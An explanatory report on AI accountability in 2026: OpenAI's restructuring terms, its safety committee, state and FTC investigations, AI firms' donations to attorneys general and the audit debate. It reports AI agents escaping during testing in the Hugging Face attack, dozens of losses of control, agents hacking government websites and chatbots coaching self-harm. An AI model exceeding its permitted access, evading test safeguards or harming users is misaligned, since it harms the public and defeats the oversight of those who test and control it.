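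Bonta put his terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Jennings put hers in a statement that she did not object to the restructuring. Their offices can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight, and they can sue if it breaks the terms. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, more than the 10 to 20% that Whitmer says OpenAI first proposed, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

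| What critics asked for | What the attorneys general obtained |
|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Mostly met: the nonprofit appoints and can replace all the company's directors |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Met for decisions on safety and security, but not for the rest of the business |
| Keep the cap on investors' profits | Not met |
| Keep artificial general intelligence for the public | Not met: the company can sell it like any other product |
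| Value the nonprofit's assets independently | Partly met: the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers, but the coalition still wants a third-party valuation |
| Separate the nonprofit's board from the company's | Mostly unmet: nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both |
| Give public officials a way to enforce OpenAI's promises | Met |

The critics got more of what they wanted on control than on money. OpenAI removed the profit cap, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which would once have ended when OpenAI achieved AGI, now last until 2032. Whitmer called the loss of the public's exclusive claim on AGI "poignant".

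How much the critics achieved depends on what the result is compared with. Whitmer thought it was much better than OpenAI's December 2024 plan, but in some sense a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI set out to be in 2015.

Other observers were more pessimistic even about control. Gioino reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing, released in November 2025, no longer contained the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thought it would make the two boards harder to hold accountable for safety. He is right about the mission statement, but the terms with the attorneys general separately cover safety decisions. Gioino also wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", confusing its shareholding with its power to choose the directors.

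### The safety committee since the agreement

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is the part of the deal that most directly affects OpenAI's models. When the deal closed, the committee had four part-time members, and Whitmer doubted that they would dare to block a product worth billions of dollars. He wanted the committee to have its own staff, and the next independent director to be a genuine expert on AI safety. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 satisfied the second request, but there is still no public sign that the committee has its own staff.

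The committee's chairman has testified that it twice asked for a delay, but it is unclear whether the committee pressed for OpenAI's best-known delay, approved it or had nothing to do with it. That delay came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and doesn't mention the committee.

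The Hugging Face attack also showed a limit to the power critics had fought hardest to preserve, the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, when there was no release to stop. The committee could have ordered better safeguards for the tests if it had known the existing ones were inadequate.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial. The coalition was particularly worried by text messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives, which made it question whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It wanted a third-party valuation before OpenAI sold shares, and a review of whether the Foundation was independent enough. Bonta does not appear to have granted either request. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a short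 summary of a Politico article, connects his later investigation with the security promises in the agreement. But press accounts of the lawsuit that followed mention no claim for breach of the agreement. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that California helped to keep in charge of OpenAI.

### A training pause and a record share sale

OpenAI moved faster in September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models. That month Transluce, an outside evaluator, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI also made disclosures about government sites and said it would resume training only when it was confident in "additional safeguards".

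These events happened close together, which suggests that outside discovery mattered. But in the same few weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, California was investigating OpenAI, and the White House was preparing to meet AI executives. Florida had also asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, and OpenAI's spokesman cited the pause in his response. Nobody outside the company can say which of these pressures was decisive.

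Some findings have had no visible effect. Ten months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, no official had announced any action over it. Google did publish the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after about three weeks of criticism, though it may have intended to anyway.

The Center for AI Safety and its allies called Anthropic unsafe in the MisAnthropic Statement, which was aimed partly at investors. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On the day the statement came out, the company announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold about 980 million at $83, according to NPR's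 *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The sale raised more than any previous initial public offering.

Investors had placed their orders in that sale before they could read the statement, so the sale is a poor test of the statement's effect on demand. The next day's trading is a slightly better one. Even if the statement deterred some buyers, there was enough demand from others to keep the shares above the offer price. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price and valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion (Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026)).

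One likely reason is that the statement contained little that was new to investors. Two of its three charges rested on documents Anthropic had already published. Investors could also see a reason to buy in the accusation that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI. The statement might still influence legislators or people choosing where to work, but that wouldn't be visible in a share price.

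### What set off official action in 2026

American officials took far more action against AI companies in 2026 than in any earlier year, mostly in response to people being hurt or computers being hacked.

On 12 June, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. According to Lyn (2026), they wanted documents on advertising, users' health data, the company's treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Many of these officials had been writing to AI companies since August 2025 about chatbots that harmed children. Their demands had little to do with boards or safety frameworks, the subjects that watchdogs such as the Midas Project had published most about.

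Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman earlier that month, in the first civil case by a state against the company. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already running a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. He also alleged that OpenAI had suppressed internal warnings (Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Former employees had been making similar allegations for two years, which may have made his claim easier to believe, but the shooting had already prompted his criminal investigation.

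More states got involved after the Hugging Face attack. In August, 15 of them demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena on 24 August, which it presented as a response to OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California investigated, issued its own subpoena and sued in November. No watchdog had discovered the attack, which the public learned about from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI.

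Watchdogs helped establish what had happened. California says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part, as METR and Redwood Research had found in August. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, a subject journalists and former staff had kept in the news. But much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that the company reported 80 or more losses of control to Bonta's office, more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

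The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its investigation in the summer. Its concerns predated that summer's incidents, but the incidents made them more urgent, according to Reuters reporting cited in ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency also planned to subpoena third parties. ChannelNews lists METR, an evaluator, among the organisations concerned, so METR might have to hand over evidence about the companies that gave it access. If companies expect this, they might show evaluators less in future.

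The FTC may not ask much of AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that there were already plenty of laws covering AI, and a senior official told the New York Post that the agency was not telling companies to stop. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

In October eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups relied on recent incidents and on executives' warnings,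 such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes badly wrong.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs such as the groups to sue only if they have lost money or property, while Bonta, as attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf without such a loss. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A judge could reject that argument without considering whether the companies' models are dangerous.

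| Official or legal action | What set it off | Watchdogs' visible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena by 42 attorneys general, June | Harm to chatbot users, especially children | Little |
| Florida's lawsuit, June | A mass shooting and harm to minors | Earlier claims by former employees about ignored warnings |
| California's inquiry, subpoena and lawsuit | The Hugging Face attack | Reconstruction of the attack; discovery of some other incidents |
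| FTC investigation | Risks to consumers, made more urgent by the summer's hacks | Possibly evidence from METR |
| Eight states' lawsuits, October | Self-harm and violence by chatbot users | Little |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit, November | Hacks by AI agents and executives' warnings | The plaintiffs are campaigners themselves |

The law partly explains this pattern, because consumer protection cases are easier to bring when officials can name a victim or a misleading statement. A missing safeguard that has not yet harmed anyone gives a prosecutor less to show a judge, although finding it early is more useful to the public. California's SB 53 was meant to fill that gap, but Bonta has not publicly enforced it against OpenAI.

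### Donations to the attorneys general's associations

The companies under investigation have been giving money to the attorneys general's political organisations. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found from tax disclosures that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others gave more than $2 million to the national campaign committees of the Democratic and Republican attorneys general between the start of 2025 and July 2026. They gave more than half of it in the last few months of that period.

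| Donor | Democratic association | Republican association |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $250,000 in June 2026 | $250,000 in the same quarter |
| Meta | $200,000 in April 2026 | $200,000 in the same quarter |
| Amazon | $125,000 in June 2026 | $125,000 in the same quarter |
| OpenAI | $75,000 in April 2025; $125,000 in March 2026 | $75,000 in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 in May 2026 |
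| xAI | $25,000 in May 2026 | None reported |

OpenAI made its first gift to the Democratic association while Bonta and Jennings, both Democrats, were deciding whether to allow its restructuring. xAI gave its $25,000 while it was suing Bonta over a law on training data and Bonta was investigating sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. Neither association answered Moore's questions.

There is no evidence that these donations bought leniency. The money went to national committees, and the sums are small for companies of this size. Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, both sued OpenAI after it had given to their parties' associations. A donor may still hope for a friendlier hearing on a settlement or a future law, which the public would find much harder to detect than a failure to sue. If watchdogs depend on attorneys general to act on their findings, they have a reason to track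 these donations too.

### When publicity changes behaviour

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson tested whether naming offenders works in American workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. Local newspapers and trade publications often covered the releases.

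The cut-off allowed Johnson to separate the effect of publicity from the seriousness of the offence. An employer facing a penalty of $41,000 has probably behaved much like one facing $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson therefore compared workplaces near employers just above the cut-off with workplaces near those just below it. He looked mainly at workplaces in the same industry as the penalised employer, which the press release had not named but which could learn from it.

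Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometres of a publicised offender than at similar workplaces near an offender just below the cut-off. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The response was stronger where workers had more bargaining power, which he took as a sign that employers were worried about how their workers would react.

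Johnson's study is good evidence that publicity can deter violations at low cost. But OSHA had inspected and penalised the employers on both sides of the cut-off, so he measured the effect of adding publicity to enforcement. He didn't test publicity without enforcement, which is what nonprofits usually have to rely on.

A nonprofit's press release is likely to have less effect than one from OSHA, for several reasons. An OSHA release reports an official finding based on an inspector's visit, while a watchdog often infers its accusation from documents, and the company can dispute the inference, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Other employers who read an OSHA release also know that inspectors are active in their area and might visit them next, but Google has no reason to expect an inspection when the Midas Project criticises OpenAI. And an employer that reads about a large penalty can avoid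 one by fixing a known hazard, whereas AI companies often disagree with their critics about what they should fix.

The nearby workplaces Johnson studied may have known little about OSHA until they read the news. The few frontier AI companies, by contrast, follow one another closely and employ lawyers to follow the regulators, so they might learn very little from one more press release. Workers' reactions, however, could matter even more in AI, because a leading researcher can easily move to a competitor. OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements that had angered its staff fits that explanation.

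A watchdog can get some of the advantages of official backing by giving its findings to someone with legal power. The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring did this from the start, which may be why it achieved more than the MisAnthropic Statement.

### Self-policing or mandatory audits

Supporters of self-policing can point out that companies usually learn about a problem first and sometimes act on it. OpenAI reported its own losses of control, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and, by the end of September 2026, had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said it was in the company's interest for people to feel that it was building AI safely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks companies can set their own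 pace. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, partly because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

Another argument against regulation is that it would protect the largest companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic spreads fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. Small developers would struggle to pay for elaborate audits. This is a good reason to exempt them, as SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties, but not to exempt a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

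Critics of self-policing reply that OpenAI showed this restraint while several governments were investigating it, so it is weak evidence of how the company would act if nobody were watching. OpenAI has admitted that before the Hugging Face attack it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. Companies that sign the White House accord also choose their own auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal government's centre for testing AI models, observed that these companies were planning to write their own auditing rules instead of asking for more oversight from that centre. He now works for Transluce, which could gain business from independent audits, but his former agency would also gain from his criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, suspects that the companies' talk of voluntary safeguards uses up political will that could have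 produced stronger measures.

A mandatory audit would remove the company's power to refuse, which is the main weakness of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. It would cover companies with poor records as well as those that want to look open. It would also give watchdogs an official finding to publicise, closer to what OSHA had. But Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that no universal standards exist for testing the safety of AI systems. Without them, an auditor might only confirm that a company had followed rules it wrote itself. Legislators could begin with simpler facts that an auditor can already check, such as whether a promised test took place, how long it lasted and who could overrule the result.

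No American law required such audits in early December 2026. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires companies to describe the role of outside evaluators but not to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety documentation, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Moore writes that Governor Kathy Hochul severely weakened the act before it became final.

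Congress had not regulated AI either. Democrats won control of it in November's midterm elections and have stressed the need for rules, but President Trump could veto a bill he disliked. Opponents of regulation are also well funded. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, which wants a national framework to override state AI laws. A few OpenAI employees gave $245,000 to a rival group that supports safety rules.

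A court could impose outside oversight sooner than a legislature. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that safety policies should apply to the whole industry, not one company. His objection to the motion is fair, since an order against OpenAI would not restrict its competitors, but it also supports passing a law that covers all of them.
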